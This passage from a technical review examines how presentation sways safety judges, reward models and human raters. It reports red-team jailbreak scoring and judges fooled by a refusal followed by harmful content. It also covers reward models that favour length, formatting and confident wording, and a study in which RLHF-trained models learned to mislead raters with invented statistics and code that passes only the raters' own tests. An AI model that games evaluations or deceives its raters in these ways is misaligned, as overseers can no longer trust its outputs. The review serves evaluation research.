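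An evaluator needs both tests, because the tie test alone would have made the order of the replies look like a minor problem. In that test, nine of the eleven judges had an order preference of 11 points or less, probably because they detected that the two replies were the same. When the replies came from different models, order was the strongest influence, and Claude 3 Haiku's win rates moved by 29 points towards whichever reply came second.

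Longer wording had little effect, and when judges did react, they mostly marked it down. This differs from the common finding that judges rating general quality favour long answers. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that longer answers in earlier studies often contained more information, whereas they told their own rewriter to add none. Judges also tended to mark down answers with a fake source, though distrust of the source may have been justified.

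A larger model was not reliably a safer choice of judge. Within each of the Llama, Claude and Mistral families, the larger model agreed with human raters more often. But Llama 3 70B, which had the highest agreement at 71%, favoured the apologetic copy by 66 points, while Command R Plus, which had the joint lowest agreement at 62%, was unaffected by the apology. The human labels reflect quality as well as safety, because raters were encouraged to pick the better-quality reply when two were equally safe. Half of the pairs concerned child sexual abuse material, so the averages may not apply to a benchmark about another topic, such as cyberattacks.

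### A preference for predictable text

Judges may be drawn to text that they find easy to predict. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a reply of *N* tokens (words or parts of words), it is

perplexity = exp[ −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token | prompt and earlier tokens) ]

where *p* is the probability the model gives to each token in turn. Text in a model's own style usually has low perplexity for that model.

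Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models' choices with people's on pairs of chatbot replies. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred GPT-4's own reply, but in only 42.5% where they preferred the other one. To find out why, the researchers tested open models, whose perplexities they could calculate. Most of these models favoured the lower-perplexity reply (the one more predictable to the model) more than people did, and for most of them, whether they had written the reply made little difference. Models that seem to favour their own work might therefore have a more general preference for familiar text.

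Later evidence suggests that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity differences and a judge's preferences, so perplexity would account for roughly 9 to 16% of the variation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favoured their own output among the most predictable quarter of texts, clearly on coding problems but only very slightly on health questions. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that merely labelling a text as the judge's own or another model's changed its score, so something other than familiarity must also have affected the scores.

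Wataoka and colleagues studied general chat with models that are now old, and they did not ask which reply was safer. Safety evaluators can still check for the same effect if the judge has open weights, by calculating the perplexity of both versions in each matched pair. If the flips mostly favour the more predictable version, that would suggest the judge is responding to familiarity as well as to the feature under test.

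### What a grading prompt can change

The easiest correction is a better prompt. Zhou and colleagues used a second, shorter prompt to instruct GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and to grade only whether the reply contained specific, usable harmful content. The flip rate for the token refusal fell from 19.9% to 1.7% (about five replies). The model and the replies were the same, so the new prompt must have caused the drop.

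It is harder to tell which part of the prompt caused the change. The original prompt already told the judge to grade content rather than tone, and warned that a refusal followed by working instructions still counts as unsafe. The two prompts also differ in length and in how they describe harm. Zhou and colleagues tried the second prompt on only one model, and most of their other judges had little room to improve. An evaluator should therefore test the exact wording they plan to use rather than assume that any instruction to ignore tone will work.

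A content-only prompt is also wrong for standards that, like the MLCommons benchmark, require a disclaimer on some kinds of advice. Even without such a prompt, judges have trouble with missing disclaimers. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled an English reply safe although it lacked a warning, but labelled the Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked one.

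Six models judged GPT-4o-mini's replies to two sets of requests. One set concerned violence, crime and similar harms, and the other concerned automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. Krippendorff's alpha measures the judges' agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For judgements of whether English replies were safe, alpha was 0.60 for the first set and −0.04 for the second. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 74% of the replies in the second set, but an alpha near 0 means that chance would produce about as much agreement.

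An invented case shows how both figures can be true. Suppose five judges call every reply safe and a sixth calls every reply unsafe. Ten of the 15 pairs of judges always agree, so raw agreement is 67%. But no judge has distinguished one reply from another, and alpha is about −0.2. The real judges behaved somewhat like this. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it, while the others mostly accepted it. The judges disagreed about policy, so controlling for style would not resolve their disagreement.

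Vishnubhotla and colleagues also had a model rewrite each piece of advice in ten ways, for example more formally or with the verdict first. Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts matched in 78% of comparisons between versions, and GPT-4o-mini's in 99%. But GPT-4o-mini's alpha was only 0.13, because it labelled almost everything safe. These figures can't isolate the effect of style, because some rewrites made an endorsement stronger or more cautious, which may change how safe the advice is. The study also lacked a thorough human check, and the judges ran at their default temperatures, so some of the variation is noise.

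When judges disagree about policy, writing the policy into the prompt helps less than one might expect. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly on whether users' requests were safe. Removing the safety definition from the prompt changed accuracy by only about two percentage points. The researchers then altered the definition. One version made any mention of self-harm safe and any sexual content unsafe, and another made even neutral information about a sensitive topic unsafe. On requests in four languages, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but the judges changed only about 5%.

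The judges seem to have understood the altered definitions, even when they didn't follow them. When the prompt called the same categories "1" and "2" and never mentioned safety, the judges followed the definitions more than twice as well. Most could also apply an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe. Alloula and colleagues conclude that safety training gives judges a fixed view of what is unsafe, which they keep applying when told to use another. This may be why the content-only prompt worked so well, since it asked GPT-4o-mini to ignore the framing but not to accept an unfamiliar idea of harm.

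Neutral labels are therefore worth trying when the policy is unusual. Alloula and colleagues did not test whether these labels also make a judge less sensitive to style, and they warn that a more adaptable judge may be easier to mislead with false information.

### Panels of judges

If each judge has a different weakness, a vote among several might cancel out those weaknesses. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried three panels that decided by majority. One contained the larger model from each family, and another contained the smaller ones. The third combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which they chose for accuracy, robustness and opposite preferences about order. All three panels agreed with human raters 70 or 71% of the time, about as often as the best single judge. The third was the least sensitive to presentation, but apologies and order still affected it.

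The members' individual scores suggest why. In the tie test, Claude 3 Sonnet favoured the apologetic copy by 46 points and Llama 3 70B by 66. Command R Plus was neutral, but the other two could outvote it. In the win-rate test, two members leaned towards the first reply and one towards the second, so the majority was again biased. A majority vote can remove a bias only if most members don't share it. The researchers also chose this panel using results from the same dataset they tested it on, so it may do less well on new replies.

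Older judges often make the same errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four of them, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, with human labels. On some types of request, the judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong. Three of the judges were each right on 51 to 59% of all replies, but on only 17 to 30% of the replies that the other three all got wrong. These were hard cases, since another judge had already flagged every reply as harmful, but evaluators would most want a second opinion on such cases.

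Current models also disagree widely. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used a panel of five models to judge 6,840 jailbreak attempts. GPT-6 Astra Pro labelled 66.5% of the responses harmful, Qwen3.8 Max 66.0%, Grok 4.6 59.2%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 58.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. An attempt counted as a success if at least four of the five judges labelled the response harmful. For the 80% of responses that Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled harmless, this meant that all four other judges had to agree that the response was harmful.

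The study used a panel because single judges tend to count a response as harmful when it merely starts in a compliant way. Zhou and colleagues saw little of this in language models. Adding a compliant-sounding preface to a refusal flipped at most 2.3% of any model's verdicts, although the keyword matcher got it wrong every time. A plain refusal may be easier to recognise than the hedged or empty answers that worried the red-teamers.

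Taking the median score can also limit the influence of one unusual panel member. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) used five models to score the harmfulness of medical answers, and the strictest gave scores about twice as high on average as the most lenient. One member was especially sensitive to privacy problems, but this rarely changed the median. That helps if the member is mistaken, but it can hide a real problem that only that member noticed. An evaluator should therefore keep the individual votes and have people read the replies the panel disagreed on and a sample of those it passed unanimously.

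### Choosing a judge

The first choice is often between a guard model and a general model with a grading prompt. Neither type is reliably better at ignoring presentation, as the contrast between Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b shows. For scoring jailbreaks, Gao recommends a dedicated classifier over a small general model. The HarmBench classifier caught 97% of harmful replies in that test, while the three general models caught between 6% and 65%. But 16.5% of the replies it flagged were harmless, and attackers can fool it much more easily by using its published weights. This is the same classifier that missed 36% of harmful stories.

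The choice of judge should then depend on its intended use. For a filter, the main concern is how many more harmful replies get through after restyling, and for a comparison of two models it is whether the judge makes different errors on each. Someone applying their own safety policy should include some test cases where it differs from the usual one, because a judge can score well on standard cases without following the policy. The ability to use new information matters more for topics that change quickly, such as slang or current events. Alloula and colleagues raised judges' F1 score, which combines missed harm and false alarms, by an average of 0.06 by explaining terms too recent for the models to know. Overall accuracy did not correlate with either following a custom policy or using new information, so an evaluator has to test each ability separately.

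The age of the models also limits these results. GPT-4o-mini, all the models that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested and all the guard models that Eiras and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier. Llama Guard 4, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and Claude Haiku 4.5 are from 2025. The red-team panel used 2026 models, but the study did not restyle any replies, so its figures show how much those judges disagree but not how much presentation sways them. Newer models may well do better, but none of these results can establish that.

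Testing a judge directly is cheap. Zhou and colleagues spent less than $10 on all eight of their judges. An evaluator choosing between two or three candidates could take a few hundred replies from the system they want to evaluate, have people label them, and run each candidate on the originals and on changed versions. The changes should include adding an opening refusal, adding a false claim about the purpose of the material, and rewriting the whole reply in another style, because each of these caused errors in a judge that had resisted one of the others. If the judge will compare pairs, the test should also swap their order. The evaluator should then keep the judge's prompt and model version fixed, and repeat the test if either changes.

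## Testing reward models for length, formatting and confidence bias

A bias in a reward model can spread to the language models that developers train with it. Most tests of reward models measure whether they prefer the correct answer, not the safe one, so part of the argument about safety is inferred from results on correctness.

### How a reward model learns presentation

Developers usually train a reward model on preference data with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one of two replies depends only on the difference between their scores. The reward model learns by minimising this loss:

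*L = −E[ log σ( R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻) ) ]*

Here *x* is the prompt, *y⁺* the preferred reply, *y⁻* the rejected one and *R* the score. The function *σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)* turns a difference in scores into a probability, so a difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 1 gives 73%. *E* is the average over all pairs in the data. The loss depends on which reply people chose but not why, so a reward model can lower the loss by using any feature that helps predict the choice.

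Even a slight imbalance in the preference data can teach a reward model to favour longer answers. In one of the datasets studied in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), raters preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time. A reward model that could only tell which answer was longer would minimise its loss on this dataset by adding a bonus *w* to that answer's score, where *σ(w)* = 0.557 and so *w* = ln(0.557/0.443) ≈ 0.23. A real reward model also uses the content, and needs no length bonus if it can recognise whatever made the longer answers better, but length is much easier to detect than quality.

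Developers then adjust the language model to maximise

*R(x, y) − λ · KL*

where KL measures how far the model has moved from its starting point and *λ* sets the penalty for moving. In theory, the best response to a bonus *w* for some feature is to multiply the odds of producing that feature by *e^(w/λ)*, if nothing else about the reply changes. Singhal and colleagues used *λ* = 0.04, which makes the multiplier about 300 for a bonus of 0.23. A feature that began in half of the replies would end up in 99.7% of them. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the calculation shows how a 56–44 split in the data can become almost a rule in the output.

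### Length and formatting in earlier reward models

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences about helpfulness, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. They then ran PPO again with a reward that depended only on how close the output was to a target length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Human raters | Upvotes | Generated by a language model |
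| Longer answer preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To find the share of the gain not due to length, they compared outputs of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, almost all the gain disappeared. The share was higher on Stack, which may partly reflect a length limit that left outputs there little room to grow. These comparisons use existing outputs, so they can't separate the effect of length from the effect of any useful content that longer answers contain.

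The length-only reward is better evidence because it is an experiment. It did about as well as the learned reward, although the judges were simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, which may favour longer answers. Such a bias can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT, picking the longest of eight outputs from the starting model gave longer answers than the length-only reward did but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that training for length under the KL penalty also taught the model to write more descriptively.

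Balancing the data by length didn't reliably solve the problem. On WebGPT it removed the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62. The reward models scored the two answers almost equally in most training pairs. When they strongly favoured one answer, rightly or wrongly, it was usually the longer one. A small number of easy pairs may therefore account for much of what the models learned.

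In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) showed that a small number of preference pairs can bias a reward model towards formatting. They removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added pairs in which the two replies were identical except that the preferred one had the formatting. Before any pairs were added, the reward model favoured the bold version of a reply 57.5% of the time and the list version 51%. When the added pairs made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, these figures rose to 88% and 77.5%. For lists, 0.14% was enough to reach 71.5%.

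They also used the biased reward models to train language models. One method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trained the language model directly on preferred and rejected replies, as ranked by the reward model. The trained models used more bold text and lists, even when the reward model had seen none of the added pairs. PPO and repeated rounds of DPO exaggerated the formatting more than a single round of DPO did, because the reward model keeps scoring new replies as the language model changes.

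Existing preference models were not all biased in the same direction. In matched pairs, GPT-4 Turbo favoured the reply with emojis 87% of the time, but a reward model called FsfairX did so only 15% of the time. Across seven models, the rate of favouring the reply with an affirmative tone ranged from 21% to 89%.

### Newer models can have the opposite length bias

Developers have since tried to remove these biases from their training data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for example, describes reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs selected through human checks and automatic labelling. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested three of the Skywork models, a recent model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and a 2023 model based on DeBERTa.

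The test uses a set of school maths questions, each with a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (184 words) and a verbose rewrite of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model succeeds when it rates the correct answer above the incorrect one. If length doesn't affect its ratings, its accuracy should be the same for the concise and verbose versions.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, verbose correct answer |
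|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa couldn't tell correct answers from wrong ones of equal length, so its 83.7% comes from preferring the longer answer. The four newer models instead chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one more often. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection in training. But the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the verbose versions nearly tripled the answers' length and may have introduced mistakes, which could explain part of the drop.

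The same five models gave longer replies higher rewards on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, with correlations between length and reward from 0.27 to 0.61. But better replies may also be longer there. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same maths question, the correlation was between −0.02 and 0.03 for the newer models and 0.30 for DeBERTa. The verbose rewrites contained a lot of padding, so perhaps the newer models penalise padding rather than length itself. An evaluator who tested only one of these settings could report a bias towards length, a bias against it or none.

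### The penalty for doubt

To test confidence, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer and left the answer unchanged. They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank the four possible replies in this order:

correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong

A reward model can reasonably prefer a direct correct answer to a hedged one, but it should not prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged correct one. Hedging the correct answer made this error much more common, lowering accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. On multiple-choice maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged correct answer to the confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

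The reward models also tended to prefer wrong answers without a hedge. On the maths questions, the four newer models favoured the hedged version of a wrong answer less than 6% of the time. Even on maths questions that these four got wrong, they preferred direct wording at least 99% of the time. The one clear exception was the AllenAI model, which favoured the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time on a set of general knowledge questions, so the penalty for hedging depends on the question as well as the model.

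In another test, the researchers labelled answers "low", "medium" or "high" confidence, then checked whether each reward model preferred higher-confidence labels on questions it could answer correctly. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model and almost zero for DeBERTa.

Fein and colleagues found that removing one direction from a reward model's internal activations substantially reduces the hedging penalty, but the same approach did not work for deference to the user. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the reward models preferred that answer 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions they had answered correctly without the suggestion.

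### Preferences for particular models' styles

A reward model might also favour text that resembles the output of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues tested this with 4,800 replies and ten language models. For each reply, they calculated

*Δs = s(m) − median of s for the other nine models*

where *s(m)* is the log-probability that model *m* gives the reply, divided by its length in bytes. A high value means that the reply is unusually predictable to this model, and not just ordinary text that every model finds predictable.

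The correlations between this measure and reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute size, but some were larger. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to text that was distinctively predictable to Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The highest corresponds to about 14% of the variation in reward rankings. These correlations come from existing replies, so they can't rule out quality as the cause. Text that resembles Qwen2.5-7B's output may be better than text that resembles an older model's. A developer should still check for this effect before using a reward model to compare language models from different families.

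### Substance against style in RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on about 1,300 prompts covering chat, code, maths and safety. Each prompt has a good and a bad reply, both written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Every good version is compared with every bad one, giving nine comparisons per prompt, including some where the bad reply is longer or more heavily formatted than the good one.

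| | Bad reply: concise | Bad reply: detailed | Bad reply: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good reply: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Good reply: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Good reply: detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

One example shows why the Hard comparisons are difficult. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly changed to "entanglement". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the end of the wrong version raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

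The best model overall in 2024 scored 89.0% on Easy comparisons but only 46.6% on Hard ones, which is below chance. Scores have since risen a long way, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2*:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
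| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| The same model, trained on more data | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

A reward model that scores well on a general test may still score poorly on Hard comparisons. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) found that INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 96.6% on their split of the original RewardBench but only 52.4% on Hard comparisons.

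A high Hard score on RM-Bench doesn't rule out other biases. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (also called Skywork-Llama-8B) scores 86.5%, but its accuracy fell by 27 points when Fein and colleagues hedged the correct answer. RM-Bench varies only length and formatting, so it can't detect a bias against hedged answers.

Its safety prompts include 284 harmful requests, for which the good reply is a refusal and the bad one complies. Style barely mattered to the best 2024 model, which preferred the refusal in 98.9% of Easy comparisons and 97.2% of Hard ones. For others it nearly decided the outcome. Liu and colleagues tested four 13-billion-parameter reward models from the same series, each trained on 60,000 comparisons from a different source. These are their scores on the harmful requests:

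| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 89.2% | 90.1% | 88.3% |
| Nectar | 95.5% | 88.2% | 70.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 86.2% | 49.2% | 16.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 87.1% | 45.5% | 8.3% |

The model trained on Chatbot Arena votes scored a harmful reply above a refusal 92% of the time when the harmful reply had the more elaborate style. The model trained partly on judgements of harmlessness was almost unaffected by style. Training on such judgements may therefore reduce this bias more than training on data with less stylistic imbalance, although the datasets differ in other ways too.

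The benchmark also includes harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to bomb an enemy base in a video game, and treats a refusal as the bad reply. One reward model, internlm2-7b-reward, scored the helpful answer above the refusal in 95% of Easy comparisons but only 49% of Hard ones, so a long, well-formatted refusal often beat a brief useful answer. Some of that preference may be fair, since a brief answer leaves out useful detail.

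Most of these safety comparisons pair a clear refusal with clear compliance. They don't include the replies that misled automatic judges, such as a refusal followed by the harmful material. The refusals and harmful replies also came from different language models, whose writing styles could have helped the reward models tell them apart.

### From a biased reward to unsafe behaviour

A penalty for doubt could train a language model to make confident errors. Suppose that a hedge lowers the reward for a correct answer by *a* and raises the reward for a wrong one by *b*. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, hedging pays when

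*(1 − p) × b > p × a*, or *p < b/(a + b)*

Under the ranking that Fein and colleagues recommend, *b* is positive, so a model gets a higher reward by hedging when it is likely to be wrong. In most of their tests, though, hedging lowered the reward for wrong answers as well as right ones. *b* is then negative, and hedging always lowers the model's expected reward, however unsure the model is. A user who asks whether two medicines are safe together would then get a guess in the same tone as a known fact.

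Experiments support parts of this chain. Studies by Singhal and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues showed that training against a biased reward exaggerates length and formatting. Fein and colleagues measured the hedging penalty on questions with known answers, but they didn't train a language model with the rewards they measured. The last step, from the hedging penalty to more confident errors, is therefore an inference. It is plausible because optimisation favours any feature that raises the score, but developers may also use other rewards, such as one for factual accuracy, that push the other way.

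The evidence that reward models favor a safe-sounding tone is less direct. The tests here don't measure whether reward models score a harmful reply higher when it includes an apology or a disclaimer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found this preference in most of the automatic judges they tested, but those were general language models. If a reward model has the same preference, training would reward the apology as well as the refusal.

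A reward model's bonus for careful tone matters more when the model fails to detect the harm. Suppose that refusing a weapons request earns 3 points more than complying, and a careful, apologetic tone adds 0.3 points. Every refusal still scores higher than every harmful answer, and a language model gains far more by refusing than by changing its tone. Now suppose the reply gives a dangerous drug dose that the reward model doesn't detect. The error doesn't lower the score, the tone still adds 0.3 points, and training makes the advice sound safer without making it safer. Pairwise accuracy can miss this bonus because it measures only whether the reward model ranks answers in the right order, not how many points tone adds.

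Safety training can teach a reward model a different bias from helpfulness training. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on harmlessness preferences, it tended to give longer responses lower scores (a correlation of about −0.3), probably because refusals are short. PPO with this reward didn't make outputs longer, but they eventually looked strange, suggesting that the model had found other shallow features to exploit.

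There is only limited evidence that reward models with higher benchmark scores produce better language models. Among the four reward models in the last table, those with higher Hard accuracy on chat produced language models with less style bias. Across maths, code and safety tasks, the correlation between RM-Bench scores and the trained language models' performance was 0.55 (*p* = 0.07).

Developers can test the missing steps on their own systems. Before training, they can add hedges and apologies to safe and unsafe replies and compare the resulting change in score with the score gap between safe and unsafe replies. After training, they can count how often the language model uses the same phrases and check whether its hedged answers are wrong more often than its confident ones. Almost all the reward models in these tests were openly available, so the results may not apply to the unpublished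 reward models that leading developers use.

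## Testing human raters

Reward models learn from human choices, so some of their biases may come from the raters. Presentation could lead raters to give higher scores, miss errors they would otherwise catch, or skip checking altogether. These effects need to be measured separately, because a rater can give a polished reply a high score and still notice what is wrong with it. Nearly all the experiments so far have asked people whether an answer was correct or good, not whether it was safe.

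### Ease of reading and judged truth

Processing fluency is the ease with which people take in information. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. Participants judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones true at chance level.

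The effect was small, with a standardised size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.13. If judgements are normally distributed, a random judgement of an easy-to-read statement is more favourable than a random judgement of a hard-to-read one about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Repeating a statement has a larger effect, with a *d* of around 0.49, which raises that figure to 64%. Repetition has also been studied much more thoroughly. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covered 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Other fluency effects may be less reliable. In a thesis, Henderson tried to replicate a finding that concrete wording makes statements seem truer, and in two experiments saw no effect larger than the smallest one of interest.

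People who see a single trivia statement have little to judge it by except how it looks. A chatbot's reply contains arguments and details that raters can assess, but its presentation can also influence them in more ways.

### Confident wording and reported errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether people report fewer errors in text that sounds confident. The researchers gave five language models hidden instructions to write in a particular manner, such as authoritatively or as if unfamiliar with the topic. The models summarised news, described products and answered how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, another scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive and complex the writing was. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives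 the share of outputs marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors in the authoritative outputs than in the ordinary ones, although the researchers found more in the authoritative ones. In the authoritative outputs, crowdworkers marked less than a tenth as many errors as the researchers did, compared with more than half as many in the cautious outputs. Complex language had no clear effect on how many factual errors crowdworkers reported, but it may have made repetition harder to notice. Crowdworkers marked repetition in 3.2% of the complex outputs, while the researchers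 marked it in 15.2%.

The researchers' percentages are rough because they checked only about 60 outputs per instruction, or 300 in total. For the authoritative outputs, the 95% Wilson interval is about 15% to 37%, but even its lower end is far above the crowdworkers' 2.2%. The researchers also knew the hypothesis when they checked the outputs. The outputs were not matched pairs, because the instructions changed the content as well as the tone. Cautious outputs, for example, tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Comparing crowdworkers with researchers on each type of output partly corrects for this, but the errors in authoritative text may have been harder to spot for reasons other than tone.

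The crowdworkers were instructed to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence per pair of outputs, and their median pay of over £13 an hour implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. That is enough time to notice a refusal, but probably not to verify every claim in two outputs.

Overall scores also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). This could be because good answers sound more assertive, but the instruction to be cautious did produce the lowest-rated outputs. In a separate analysis of error types, refusals lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Public preference leaderboards, which rank models by people's votes, depend on the same kind of overall judgement. The raters' apparent preference for assertive answers might also be one source of the penalty that reward models apply to hedged answers, though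 nobody has traced a link from these raters to a reward model.

None of this directly concerns safety. Fewer than 1% of the outputs in the first experiment were harmful, so Hosking and colleagues left harmfulness out of the experiment on tone.

### Longer explanations and confidence

An explanation can also make people more confident in an answer without helping them judge whether it is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 179 people estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Each person saw 40 answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The wording also varied, expressing low,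 medium or high confidence.

People trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and trusted the bare statements least. To test whether the extra text helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated

AUC = P(confidence in a correct answer > confidence in an incorrect answer)

for randomly chosen correct and incorrect answers. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the evidence moderately favoured no difference between them. A long explanation contains more reasons as well as more words, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of length. But if the extra reasons had been useful, people should have become better at spotting wrong answers.

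The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did so with an AUC of only about 0.6, so the explanations conveyed little of the information in those probabilities.

"I am not sure" lowered people's confidence and "I am sure" raised it, even though the experiment assigned these phrases regardless of the model's confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, people told right answers from wrong ones better than those who read the ordinary explanations. Raters who mark down every hedge would therefore penalise information they could have used.

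The participants mostly lacked expertise in the subjects, and experts might gain more from a long explanation. On the multiple-choice questions, the participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

### Missed errors under time limits

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured missed errors more directly. They trained models with reinforcement learning and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without saying which was which. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a story was correct, given the story and the model's argument. In the other, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could write and run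 their own tests. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that people approved, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task | Reward used in training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
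| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved, and the raters tried at least as hard after training as before. They still used the full three minutes on the story questions. On the programs, they spent slightly longer (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. They were also paid more for correct judgements.

The task was hard even before training, when raters got 41 to 43% of the story questions wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, so reading one in three minutes would mean reading several times faster than most people can. Raters with an hour to read might have been harder to mislead, but Wen and colleagues did not test that.

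Only part of the change was in presentation. After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, with less obvious fallacies and more convincing invented evidence. In one case, the model made up a passage with economic statistics, and the rater wrote that the "statement and statistics" supported the answer. An invented statistic is a false claim, so removing it would change the substance of the argument. The programs became less polished, with fewer helper functions and a more tangled structure, which made raters rely on their own simple tests instead of reading the code. One such program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the version from before training, yet it passed every test the raters wrote.

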